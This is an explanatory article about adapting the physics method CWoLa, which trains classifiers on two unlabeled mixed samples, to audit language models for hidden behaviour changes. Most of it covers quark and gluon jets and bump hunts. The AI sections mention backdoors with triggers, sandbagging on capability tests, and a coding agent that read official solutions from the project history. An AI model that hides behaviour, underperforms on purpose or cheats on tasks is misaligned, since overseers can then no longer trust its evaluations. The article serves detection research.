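# Finding hidden behavior changes in AI models by comparing mixed samples

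## How two mixed samples can reveal a hidden behavior

Classification without labels (CWoLa, pronounced "koala") is a way to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, when nobody knows which class any single example belongs to. It comes from particle physics, where colliders produce enormous numbers of collisions whose origins are unlabeled. Physicists often have two collections of collisions that contain different shares of the interesting kind. They train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, and that classifier also separates the interesting collisions from the rest. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) introduced the method in *Classification without labels* and proved that with unlimited data it matches a classifier trained on true labels. They expected it to work for any problem where mixtures are available but labels are not.

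AI developers can face a similar problem. Suppose a company is about to replace one version of a language model with a newer one. Its engineers have run the same prompts through both and kept 10,000 responses from each. They worry that the new version picked up some fault in training, but they have no example of it and could not describe it. Reading 20,000 responses is slow, and using another language model as a judge works only if the judge's instructions cover the fault. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a command that a coding agent had used to look up the official solution in a project's history. The model rated the command as unsuspicious until they supplied a report of the problem. But if the fault exists, one set of responses probably contains more of it than the other, and the engineers have both sets.

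### Hidden behaviors

A hidden behavior is one that a model shows only on some inputs or occasions and that ordinary testing misses. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that such behaviors "activate only under narrow conditions".

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be as small as one odd marker word in the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a useful detector cannot assume anything about the trigger or the behavior it sets off. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. It matters because developers and governments use such tests to decide which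 safeguards a model needs. A side effect of fine-tuning is an unintended change that comes from training an existing model further on new data. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, point out that developers usually check a modified model against the goal of the modification, but its style, apparent personality or coherence may also have changed.

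### The mixture equation

Let x stand for whatever researchers record about a response. It could be the words, the length, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A mixed sample M then has the distribution

p_M(x) = f p_S(x) + (1 − f) p_B(x)

Here p_S is the distribution of the signal, the responses that show the hidden behavior, and p_B is the distribution of the background, all other responses. The background includes ordinary mistakes and clumsy answers, as long as they are not the behavior in question. The signal fraction f is the share of the sample that is signal, and we don't need to know it. Two samples give two such equations, with fractions f1 and f2 but the same p_S and p_B. If f1 and f2 are equal, the samples have identical distributions, so comparing them reveals nothing.

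*HaloScope* (2024) applies this equation to language models, treating unlabeled responses from chat applications as a mixture of hallucinated and truthful answers. It uses only one mixed sample, though, so it does not rely on a difference between two fractions.

Suppose the hidden behavior is an unprompted product recommendation that appears in 0.1% of the old version's responses and 2% of the new version's. In piles of 10,000 responses each, that makes 10 signal responses in the old pile and 200 in the new one. Suppose also that a certain phrase occurs in half of all signal responses and 1% of background responses. It will then appear in about 105 responses in the old pile and 198 in the new one. Only 100 of those 198 are signal, so an engineer would learn very little from any single response containing the phrase, but the phrase is almost twice as common in the new pile as in the old one.

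### Scores and likelihood ratios

A classifier usually gives each response a numerical score, and the user chooses the cutoff above which a response counts as signal. A low cutoff catches most of the signal along with a lot of background, while raising it reduces the background but misses more signal. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of signal caught against the share of background caught by mistake, for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal response scores higher than a randomly chosen background response. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

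The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one distribution than under another. For the phrase above, the ratio of signal to background is 50% divided by 1%, or 50. The ratio of new pile to old pile is 198 to 105, or about 1.9. Mixing makes the ratio much smaller, but it stays above 1, and ranking responses by either ratio gives the same order. This preserved order is the core of the CWoLa theorem.

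The shrinkage does affect what a developer can measure. It follows from the mixture equation that, for any given score,

AUC between the piles = 0.5 + (f1 − f2) × (AUC between signal and background − 0.5)

A classifier that separates signal from background with an AUC of 0.95 is very good. If signal makes up 2% of one mixed sample and 0.1% of the other, the same classifier separates the two samples with an AUC of 0.509. The engineers don't know which examples are signal, so they can compute only the second AUC, which is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

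### Telling a small difference from chance

To judge whether 0.509 reflects a real difference, a tester uses a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test starts from the assumption that they do, called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In *VERaiPHY*, a statistics primer for physicists, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) warn against misreading it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is a common mistake. The tester fixes a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and reports a difference when the p-value falls below it. The false alarm rate is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none, and in a valid test it is no higher than the threshold. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference.

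To run a permutation test, the tester computes a measure of difference between the piles, such as the AUC on responses that the classifier did not train on. The tester then shuffles the labels "old" and "new" at random and recomputes the measure, doing this B times. If k of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1). *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a collection of documents went into a model's training. With 999 shuffles, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.001. The procedure is sound only if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. When both versions have answered the same prompts, for instance, the tester should swap labels within each prompt, not across the whole collection. The paper also shows that if the real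 distribution of scores differs from an interchangeable one by at most δ in the probability of any event, the false alarm rate can rise by up to δ.

In the running example, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.004 when all 10,000 responses per pile are used for testing, so an observed AUC of 0.509 is roughly two standard deviations from 0.5. If half the responses are used to train the classifier instead, 0.509 is only about one and a half standard deviations from 0.5, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would miss the fault more often than not.

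The AUC is not very sensitive to rare signals, because it averages over all cutoffs while the signal sits among the top scores. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of search methods in physics, cite recent studies in which statistics built on the likelihood ratio beat ordinary classifier metrics. The count of 198 against 105 for a single phrase is a gap of about five standard deviations, but that significance would hold only if the engineers had chosen the phrase beforehand. Trying thousands of phrases and reporting the most striking one inflates the significance, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. Even better statistics can miss some changes, because, as Amram and colleagues note, no test has power against all possible differences.

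### One odd response or too many ordinary ones

Much work on anomaly detection looks for outliers, single examples that are improbable given the rest of the data. CWoLa is instead used to find what physicists call collective anomalies, in which each example is unremarkable and only the number of them is unexpected.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a clear example of a behavior change that showed up only across many responses. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and would not stand out to an outlier detector, but use of the word across all of ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a side effect of fine-tuning for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward signal had favored metaphors with creatures.

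Niu and colleagues make the same point statistically. Testing each document in a collection separately, with a correction for the number of tests, can miss a shift in the collection as a whole. When the evidence is weak and spread over several documents, no single result may be extreme enough to raise the alarm. Work on language models offers some practical support. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports better detection from methods that evaluate whole batches than from methods that take test points one at a time.

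Comparisons also have a mathematical advantage over outlier detection. An outlier detector in effect scores each example by 1/p_B, its rarity in the background. Amram and colleagues show that this rarity depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates can turn a sparse region into a dense one, and for a single variable, some choice of coordinates makes every value equally common. A ratio of two densities stays the same, because the correction factor appears in both and cancels. This helps with text, where the embedding is chosen largely for convenience, provided that the embedding preserves the information that distinguishes the signal. Outlier detection is still useful for finding a response so bad that even one occurrence matters, since a comparison of populations can easily miss it.

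### Where the two samples could come from

Amram and colleagues say there is no general recipe for constructing the mixed samples; physicists rely on knowledge of their own field. At least three arrangements seem possible for AI systems.

The engineers in the example have two model versions and one set of prompts, and the older or trusted version serves as the reference model. Pope and colleagues use this setup, sending each prompt to both models under the same sampling settings and comparing responses within groups of related prompts. Otherwise, a difference between the questions would look like a difference between the models. Even with matched prompts, retraining can have other effects, and the new version may write longer answers, use more headings or know more. Planting a backdoor also has side effects. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, compared backdoored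 models with a cleanly fine-tuned control. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks mostly changed little, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 points.

A tester can also keep the model fixed and vary the kind of prompt. This suits behaviors that depend on context, such as sandbagging on questions that look like a test. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5 on ordinary coding tasks with GPT-5 on altered tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. OpenAI's figures for the Nerdy personality amount to the same type of comparison. Nerdy traffic made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were roughly 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. However, different prompts also produce different answers for legitimate reasons. The model was instructed to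 use playful language in the Nerdy personality, so a classifier trained on these two samples would learn to detect playfulness in general, with goblins as a small part of it.

The third arrangement compares samples from one service at two dates, or through two channels, such as the developer's own interface and a reseller's. An outsider who can only send queries can do this. If the samples are real traffic, the users and their topics may differ between them. If the tester sends fixed prompts, the sampling settings, the operator's standing instructions, and the hardware and software that run the model may still differ. For example, goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in mid-March 2026 because OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality. Someone who compared traffic from February and April could easily have attributed the drop to retraining.

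All of these are cases of background shift, a difference between the background examples of the two samples that a classifier can mistake for signal. Amram and colleagues call a shared background the key assumption of the method. They warn that when signal is rare, any mismatch in the background will typically dominate the training, and the classifier will learn the mismatch. Suppose the new model opens 30% of its answers with a heading and the old one 20%. That ten-point gap is far easier to learn than a fault whose share rose by 1.9 points. The AUC formula gives a rough check for background shift. If the backgrounds were identical, an AUC of 0.7 between the samples would require signal fractions at least 40 points apart, so a developer who sees 0.7 while looking for a rare fault has almost certainly found something else.

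### Whether anyone has tried it

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that applies CWoLa itself to language models by training a classifier on two mixed samples of model behavior and using it to pick out the hidden part. Physicists have used this kind of training in collider searches and to find streams of stars in astronomical data. In May 2026, Amram and colleagues called its extension to additional domains "an open research direction".

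Machine-learning researchers study the same setting under the name unlabeled-unlabeled learning. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) also defines it as two unlabeled datasets that share class distributions but differ in class proportions. It treats the proportions as weak supervision, whereas CWoLa does not need them for training. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) applies the idea to two collections of text, but to clean up labels rather than audit a model. Niu and colleagues run a proper two-sample test on scores from language models, but they use documents whose status they already know to help build the scores.

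Hodoscope comes closest to this approach. It summarizes each action of an AI agent, computes an embedding of the summary, places the actions on a two-dimensional map and highlights regions where one group is denser than the others, all without prior labels. On the impossible coding tasks, where cheating made up 1.1% of actions, the first confirmed case was about the fourth action in the tool's suggested reading order, compared with about the ninety-first in random order. Zhong and colleagues also found a previously unreported flaw in the coding benchmark Commit0, whose files still had the original solutions in their version history. After the maintainers removed them, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

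These results make it plausible that differences between unlabeled groups can help people find faults they had not thought of, even at a signal fraction near 1%. They do not show how well CWoLa would perform, because Hodoscope trains no classifier. Zhong and colleagues also describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test, so it has no false alarm rate. A person must still read the highlighted actions and decide whether they are cheating or just a different way of working.

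## Quark and gluon jets: learning from mixed samples

Metodiev and colleagues developed CWoLa for a problem in which physicists had plenty of labeled examples but good reason to distrust the labels. Quarks and gluons are particles inside protons. When a collision knocks one loose, it turns into a narrow spray of other particles called a jet. Jets that start from gluons tend to be wider and contain more particles than jets that start from quarks. Telling them apart helps in searches for new particles, because many of the signals physicists look for consist mostly of quark jets, while the ordinary collisions that hide them produce mostly gluon jets.

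### Labels from a simulation

A detector records the spray but not the particle that started it, so real jets come without labels. Physicists therefore trained their classifiers on simulated collisions, where the program records what started each jet. But a classifier can learn features of the simulation that real jets lack. The ATLAS Collaboration (2014), in *Light-quark and gluon jet discrimination in pp collisions*, measured the difference in performance using one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). At a cutoff that kept half of the quark jets, about 25% of gluon jets also got through in real data, compared with 10% in a standard simulation.

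The simulations also disagreed with one another. *Systematics of quark/gluon tagging* (Gras, Höche and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them and found that modest differences in the predicted jets led to large differences in how well a classifier should separate quark jets from gluon jets. The simulations disagreed mostly about gluon jets, because physicists had tuned them largely on electron-positron collisions, which constrain quark jets much better. The paper also calls the labels "fundamentally ambiguous", since a jet consists of many particles, none of which is a free quark or gluon.

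An AI developer who writes artificial examples of a fault and trains a detector on them takes a similar risk, because real cases of the fault may look different. CWoLa avoids the problem by training on real data. Collisions that produce a single jet and a Z boson (a heavy particle that is easy to recognize) yield mostly quark jets. Collisions that produce two jets (dijets) yield a larger share of gluon jets. Physicists can tell these two kinds of collision apart without knowing whether a quark or a gluon started any particular jet.

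### The theorem and its proof

Two mixed samples, M1 and M2, have signal fractions f1 and f2, where f1 is larger. L is the likelihood ratio p_S / p_B of signal to background, and R is the likelihood ratio p_M1 / p_M2 of the two samples. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, selecting examples by likelihood ratio keeps the most signal for any given share of background let through. The best classifier for signal against background therefore ranks examples by L, and the best classifier for M1 against M2 ranks them by R. Metodiev and colleagues proved that these two rankings are the same.

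To prove it, substitute the mixture equation for each sample:

R = (f1 p_S + (1 − f1) p_B) / (f2 p_S + (1 − f2) p_B)

Dividing the top and bottom by p_B gives

R = (f1 L + 1 − f1) / (f2 L + 1 − f2)

and the derivative of R with respect to L is

dR/dL = (f1 − f2) / (f2 L + 1 − f2)²

The squared denominator is positive, so the derivative has the same sign as f1 − f2. If f1 is greater than f2, R rises with L, and sorting examples by R gives the same order as sorting them by L. If f1 is less than f2, the order is reversed, so the user needs to know which sample is richer in signal.

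Dividing by p_B works only because the same p_B appears in the numerator and denominator, so the mixed samples must share a background distribution. They must share a signal distribution for the same reason. Physicists call these two requirements together sample independence, and most of the practical difficulties with CWoLa come from them.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem describes only the ideal classifier. In *Higgs Production Classifier using Weak Supervision*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used CWoLa to separate two ways of producing Higgs bosons. They note that the guarantee requires unlimited data and model capacity. Their samples were small, and they improved the results by adding copies of each collision rotated around the beam, which gave the network new inputs with the same physics.

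Mixing also pushes the ratios close together, which makes them harder for a classifier to rank in practice. With the engineers' fractions of 2% and 0.1%, R is 20 for a response that only the fault could produce, about 1.17 for a response with L = 10, and 0.98 for one that the fault never produces. Every response with L below 1 has an R between 0.98 and 1, so a real classifier is unlikely to put those responses in the right order. This does little harm, because nobody needs to read them. A more serious concern is that random error may push some of them above the faulty ones.

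### Three types of response

A small example shows how the theorem works and how it can fail. Suppose the fault is again an unprompted product recommendation, and the engineers sort responses into three types: those that name a brand, those with a bulleted list but no brand, and those in plain text. Signal makes up 10% of the first sample and 2% of the second.

| | Brand | List | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
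| Signal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Background | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Signal ÷ background (L) | 7.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| First sample | 0.160 | 0.290 | 0.550 |
| Second sample | 0.112 | 0.298 | 0.590 |
| First ÷ second (R) | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

For the brand type, the first sample's share is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.16. Ranking the response types by the ratio of their shares in the two samples gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of their shares in signal and background. In the first sample, 44% of the brand responses are signal, compared with 10% of all responses.

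Suppose retraining also made the new version use lists more often. The background in the first sample becomes 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, while the second sample and the signal stay the same.

| | Brand | List | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, shifted background | 0.115 | 0.425 | 0.460 |
| First ÷ second (R) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 0.78 |

Lists now rank first, although they are less common in signal than in background. Fewer than 5% of the list responses in the first sample are signal, so the engineers would find more signal by reading responses at random. The brand type is a better clue than before, since 61% of its responses in the first sample are now signal, but its ratio has dropped to almost 1.

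Splitting the difference between the samples into two parts shows what went wrong. If p_B1 and p_B2 are the two backgrounds, then

p_M1 − p_M2 = (f1 − f2)(p_S − p_B2) + (1 − f1)(p_B1 − p_B2)

The first part comes from the signal and the second from the background shift. For brand responses they are +0.048 and −0.045, which nearly cancel. For lists they are −0.008 and +0.135. The signal's part shrinks as the difference in fractions shrinks, but the factor multiplying the background shift is close to 1 whenever signal is rare, so even a small mismatch can dominate. Collecting more responses does not help, because the classifier only converges on the wrong order.

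### Experiments with known answers

Metodiev and colleagues first tried CWoLa on an artificial problem in which each example was a single number, drawn from one bell curve for signal and another for background. They divided the number's range into 50 bins and scored each bin by its count in the first sample divided by its count in the second. Each training sample contained 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The signal fractions of the two samples always added up to 100%, so if one sample was 80% signal, the other was 20%.

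With enough examples and well-separated fractions, CWoLa matched a classifier trained on the true labels. It did poorly when the samples were small or both fractions were close to 50%. Learning from label proportions, an older method that needs to know the fractions, showed nearly the same pattern. Knowing the fractions evidently did little to improve the ranking, and using wrong values also had fairly little effect on the older method unless those values were close to 50%.

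Performance drops because, in any one bin, the gap between the two mixed samples is only f1 − f2 times the gap between pure signal and pure background, while the random scatter stays the same in this symmetric setup. Measuring the smaller gap equally well takes 1/(f1 − f2)² times as many examples, which is about 3 times as many for an 80/20 mixture, 25 times for 60/40 and 100 times for 55/45. Rare signals need a separate calculation.

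The second experiment used simulated jets from the decay of a heavy particle into either two quarks or two gluons. The classifier, a small neural network with two layers of 30 units, received five numbers for each jet: a count of the particles, a measure of how unevenly they share the momentum, and three measures of how widely they spread. The physicists trained it on 25,000 or 150,000 jets, repeating the training ten times for each mixture.

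With 150,000 jets and an 80/20 mixture, the network performed about as well as an identical one trained on true labels, and better than any of the five measurements alone. Performance again fell as the fractions converged, but with the larger training set the drop began when the fractions were closer together. An 80/20 mixture is far from the engineers' situation, because a fault that appeared in 80% of a new model's responses could be found without a special method.

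A more important limitation, which the physicists state openly, is that they made the mixtures artificially by shuffling pure quark and gluon samples together, so both mixtures had exactly the same background. The experiment shows that an ordinary network can get close to the theoretical optimum with a realistic amount of data. The physicists left for later the question of whether samples from two different kinds of collision share a background.

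### Samples from different collisions

The first results were encouraging. In *Learning to Classify from Impure Samples with High-Dimensional Data*, Komiske, Metodiev and colleagues (2018) simulated the two kinds of collision that physicists would use in practice, with 88% quark jets in the Z-boson sample and 37% in the dijet sample. They gave the network a 33-by-33-pixel image of each jet instead of five summary numbers. The AUC for quarks against gluons was 0.8626, compared with 0.8621 for artificial mixtures with the same fractions, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated trainings. Performance also kept improving as the training set grew from 100,000 to a million jets.

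*An operational definition of quark and gluon jets* (2018) also found, in simulations, that quark jets from the two sources had very similar distributions, as did gluon jets. In *Investigating the Topology Dependence of Quark and Gluon Jets* (2018), quark jets from the two sources differed by at most 0.4% on a standard measure of separation. However, these results come from the same type of simulation whose errors had motivated CWoLa, and a program that models gluon jets badly may also miss how they vary between processes.

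*Quark Gluon Jet Discrimination with Weakly Supervised Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on mixed samples can go wrong even in simulation. The researchers trained two deep networks and a boosted decision tree, a simpler method that used a handful of summary features. When tested on pure quark and gluon jets, the decision tree did better, although the networks had more information. The angle between the jet and the beam was distributed differently in the two mixed samples, and the networks had learned to use it to tell the samples apart, at the expense of the difference between quarks and gluons. When the researchers trained them only on jets at large angles to the beam, the networks outperformed the decision tree, even on test jets at all angles.

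The networks apparently inferred the angle from the particles in the jet, although it was not one of their inputs. Similarly, deleting every heading and list from two language models' responses would probably not stop a powerful classifier from recognizing the new version by other features of its style. Lee and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they had pure test samples, which the engineers in the example lack.

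Dolan, Gargalionis and Ore (2023), in *Quark-versus-gluon tagging in CMS Open Data with CWoLa and TopicFlow*, applied the method to real collision data. They used about 42,000 jets from Z-boson collisions and 82,000 from dijet collisions, which CMS, another LHC detector, recorded in 2011. They compared a CWoLa classifier trained on these jets with a conventional one trained on labeled simulated jets.

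| AUC for quarks against gluons | Simulated jets | Real jets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated labels | 0.768 | 0.658 |
| CWoLa, trained on real data | 0.707 | 0.730 |

Each classifier did better on the kind of data it had trained on. CWoLa still did better on real jets under each of three assumptions about the fractions of quark jets. This is the best evidence here that training on real mixtures can work better than training on imperfect labels.

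The estimate for real jets has a weakness, however. Without true labels, Dolan and colleagues calculated it from how well each classifier separated the two samples, assuming both the fractions and sample independence. A classifier that exploited a difference between the backgrounds would separate the samples better and so get a higher estimate. In simulation, sample independence held approximately, but the CWoLa scores for jets of the same type differed between the two sources by up to 25% in the worst regions, more than any other quantity they examined. Part of CWoLa's lead may therefore come from background shift, and the real data alone are not enough to determine how much.

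### Noisy labels and the signal fractions

After developing CWoLa, Metodiev and colleagues learned that statisticians had already proved a version of the theorem for a problem that sounds different. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues studied data in which every example has a label but some labels are wrong. They wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in detectors for nuclear safeguards, where even a laboratory cannot produce a pure sample of either.

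Learning from mixed samples becomes learning from noisy labels if we label everything in the first sample "signal" and everything in the second "background". With signal fractions of 10% and 2%, 90% of the "signal" labels and 2% of the "background" labels are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues require these two error rates to add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to f1 > f2. Here they add up to 0.92. The errors must also be random within each true class, which is the shared-background condition again. If harmless responses with lists are more likely than other harmless responses to be labeled "signal", the errors are not random and the theorem does not apply.

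This line of work also shows when someone can recover the fractions themselves. According to the formula for R, its smallest possible value, at L = 0, is (1 − f1)/(1 − f2). Its largest, as L grows without limit, is f1/f2. Calling these a and b, the solution is

f1 = (1 − a) / (1 − a/b) and f2 = f1/b

For fractions of 10% and 2%, a is 0.918 and b is 5, and the formulas give the right answer. But R reaches those extremes only if the data contain regions of almost pure signal and almost pure background. Blanchard and colleagues call signal and background distributions that meet this condition mutually irreducible, meaning that neither contains a share of the other. Two bell curves with equal widths and different centers qualify, because one of them dominates completely far out on each side. If the widths differ, the condition fails in one direction.

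The three types of response fail it too, since every type occurs in both signal and background. Although the ranking is perfect, the extremes of R in the first table, 0.93 and 1.43, would give estimated fractions of 19.5% and 13.7%, far above the true values of 10% and 2%. The estimate for a rare fault will usually be too high, because background that resembles the signal is counted as signal. The goblins in OpenAI's models would have caused this problem, since an ordinary answer about folklore can also mention a goblin.

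Without irreducibility, many combinations of fractions and distributions fit the same two samples. Blanchard and colleagues prove that exactly one of these combinations is mutually irreducible, and that it makes signal and background as different as the data allow. The trivial solution, in which each sample is pure, makes them the least different. For the engineers, the trivial solution would mean that the new version has no hidden minority of faulty responses and answers everything a little differently. Statistics alone cannot rule this out, so someone has to read the responses.

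The estimate for real jets depends heavily on the assumption. Dolan and colleagues estimated that 65% of the jets in their Z-boson sample were quark jets if quarks and gluons were mutually irreducible, and 78% if they overlapped as much as in simulation, with a statistical uncertainty of only about one percentage point on each figure. The extremes of R are also hard to find because few examples lie there. In *Simplex Demixing*, de la Fuente and Thaler (2026) note that the simplest method, which looks for the most extreme bins, is sensitive to this scarcity. Alternatives fit a smooth curve to the ratio or use the slopes at the two ends of the ROC curve.

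The 2017 theorem also covers only two classes. A retrained model might have two separate faults, and a single score would mix them together. In July 2026, two groups extended the method to separate up to M classes using M samples of different composition, provided that each class has a region that no other class occupies. A classifier trained to guess which sample an example came from gives one probability per sample, and for three classes these outputs fill a triangle whose corners are the pure classes. De la Fuente and Thaler found seven categories in 14 simulated jet samples, and five of the categories corresponded closely to particular types of quark or to gluons.

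Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on photographs of galaxies in *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry*. Using 20 artificial mixtures of ten galaxy types, their best method classified 58% of images correctly without being given the proportion of each type in each mixture, compared with 66% when given the true proportions and 80% with full supervision. They warn that if a class looks different from one sample to another, the recovered classes may reflect peculiarities of the samples, and they recommend checking the results against labeled examples. A developer with several versions of a model could try this approach, but all the versions would have to share the same background, which is harder to achieve than with two.

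### Choosing a cutoff

A ranking is enough for someone who reads responses from the top until time runs out. An automatic filter also needs a cutoff, and Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021) write in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* that choosing it is the only difficult part of learning from labels with random errors. Suppose the engineers want to flag only responses that are more likely than not to be signal. In a sample with 10% signal, this requires L above 9. The cutoff on R is then 1.55 if the other sample contains 2% signal, but 1.29 if it contains 5%. The engineers can measure R, but they don't know which cutoff applies because they don't know how much signal each sample contains.

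Only a cutoff of 1 is independent of the fractions, since R exceeds 1 exactly when L does. Flagging everything above it minimizes the balanced error, which is the average of the share of signal missed and the share of background wrongly flagged. When signal is rare, this rule flags far too much background. If 2% of responses were signal and the three types otherwise stayed the same, it would flag all responses that name a brand, and 88% of those would be harmless.

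Metodiev and colleagues suggest training on large samples of unknown composition and then setting the cutoff with two small samples whose fractions are known. If r1 and r2 are the shares of the small samples that score above a cutoff, then

r1 = f1 e_S + (1 − f1) e_B

r2 = f2 e_S + (1 − f2) e_B

where e_S is the share of all signal above the cutoff and e_B the share of all background. With known fractions, these are two equations with two unknowns. For the brand type, r1 is 0.16 and r2 is 0.112, which gives e_S = 0.7 and e_B = 0.1, as it should. Repeating the calculation at every cutoff produces the whole ROC curve.

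The small samples should differ as much as possible in composition. With 1,000 responses in each and fractions of 10% and 2%, the standard error on e_S is about 0.18, so an estimate of 0.7 would be nearly useless. With fractions of 80% and 20%, the standard error falls to about 0.02. Physicists can often calculate the fractions from theory, which predicts how many quarks a type of collision produces more reliably than the details of a jet. AI developers have no such theory and would have to label responses by hand. They should read a random selection from each range of scores, because the signal examples at the top of the ranking are the easiest cases and using only those would make e_S look too high.

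Pfahler and colleagues set a cutoff without labeling anything. Their telescope watches a patch of sky containing a suspected source of gamma rays and five patches of the same size around it. Unwanted particles arrive evenly from all directions, so about one sixth of them fall in the patch with the source. The researchers choose the cutoff that makes the excess of events from that patch most statistically significant. Engineers could choose a cutoff the same way, using the excess of high-scoring responses from the new model. They would then need fresh responses to calculate a p-value, because of the look-elsewhere effect. The astronomers also know in advance how the background divides between their samples, an advantage that is hard to reproduce with language models.

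## Searches for unknown particles: how rare a signal can be found

In the quark and gluon studies, neither kind of jet was rare. A search for an unknown particle is closer to the engineers' problem, because the signal may be one collision in a thousand, nobody knows what it looks like, and it may not exist. *Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning* (Collins, Howe and Nachman, 2019) adapted CWoLa to this kind of search. Its experiments and several later ones give fairly concrete figures for how rare a signal can be before the method stops working.

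### The bump hunt

A heavy particle usually decays before it reaches a detector, but physicists can calculate its mass from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. If they do this for every collision and plot the results, ordinary collisions form a smooth, falling curve, while a new particle adds a bump near its mass. To test for a bump, physicists fit a smooth curve to the data on either side of a chosen mass window, in regions called sidebands. They use the curve to predict how many collisions the window should contain, then compare the prediction with the actual count. If they don't know the particle's mass, they slide the window along and repeat the test. This method, called a bump hunt, helped physicists discover many particles, including the Higgs boson in 2012.

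An ordinary bump hunt uses only one number per collision, the mass, and ignores the rest, such as the shapes of the jets. Physicists could use those shapes if they knew what the new particle's jets looked like, but then they would be searching only for that particle. Collins and colleagues realized that the window and its sidebands are already two mixed samples. If a new particle has a mass inside the window, the window has the higher signal fraction. They train a classifier to tell window collisions from sideband collisions using features other than the mass, keep only the collisions with the highest scores, and run the bump hunt again on those. The CWoLa theorem implies that the ideal classifier for this task also ranks collisions by how signal-like they are, even though nobody has specified the signal.

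The theorem requires the background to have the same features in the window as in the sidebands. If a feature rose with mass, the classifier could distinguish the window from the sidebands without any signal, and the selection could then create an artificial bump. Collins and colleagues therefore chose twelve measurements of jet mass and shape that had little relation to the combined mass of the two jets.

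AI developers could use a similar arrangement to look for a fault that affects a service for a limited time. Responses from one week would be the window, and those from the weeks before and after would be the sidebands. Using both sides helps if the average length of responses is rising steadily, because the weeks before and after will together have about the same average as the week between them.

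### A toy experiment

Collins and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. The window contained 10,000 background events and 300 signal events, and the sidebands contained another 10,000 background events. Each event had two features, x and y. Background events were spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, while signal events all fell in a smaller square at its center, with sides of length 0.2.

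Without a classifier, the 300 extra events amount to 3 standard deviations, since the count of 10,000 background events typically varies by about 100. An ideal classifier would keep only events in the small square, which covers 4% of the area and so contains about 400 background events. Their count typically varies by 20, so the 300 signal events would amount to 15 standard deviations.

The researchers trained a neural network on the window and sideband labels, with no information about the small square. When they kept the 10% of events with the highest scores, the significance rose from 3 to 9.4 standard deviations. Keeping 5% gave 10.8, but keeping 1% gave only 3.4, because signal made up almost 3% of the events in the window and that cutoff discarded most of it. Because of random variation, even the ideal classifier would have reached only 13.9 on this dataset.

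But a single network is not reliable. When the researchers trained 100 networks on the same data, about 5% failed to find the signal. They then shrank the signal square and reduced the number of signal events so that an ideal classifier would still reach 15 standard deviations.

| Side of signal square | Signal events | Significance without a classifier | Significance with an ideal classifier | Networks that found the signal |
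|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 3 | 15 | about 95% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 1.5 | 15 | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 75 | 0.75 | 15 | about 5% |

The data contained enough information in all three cases, so the failures came from the training. Collins and colleagues suspect their rule for when to stop training. They evaluated each network at a cutoff that let through 2% of sideband events, but the two smaller squares covered only 1% and 0.25% of the background. Some networks also learned chance clusters in the training data. With two features, a person could probably have spotted the signal on a plot. That doesn't work with many features, since dividing each of twelve features into ten ranges produces a trillion cells, nearly all of them empty.

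When signal and background had identical features, the classifier had nothing to learn, and using it slightly lowered the average significance.

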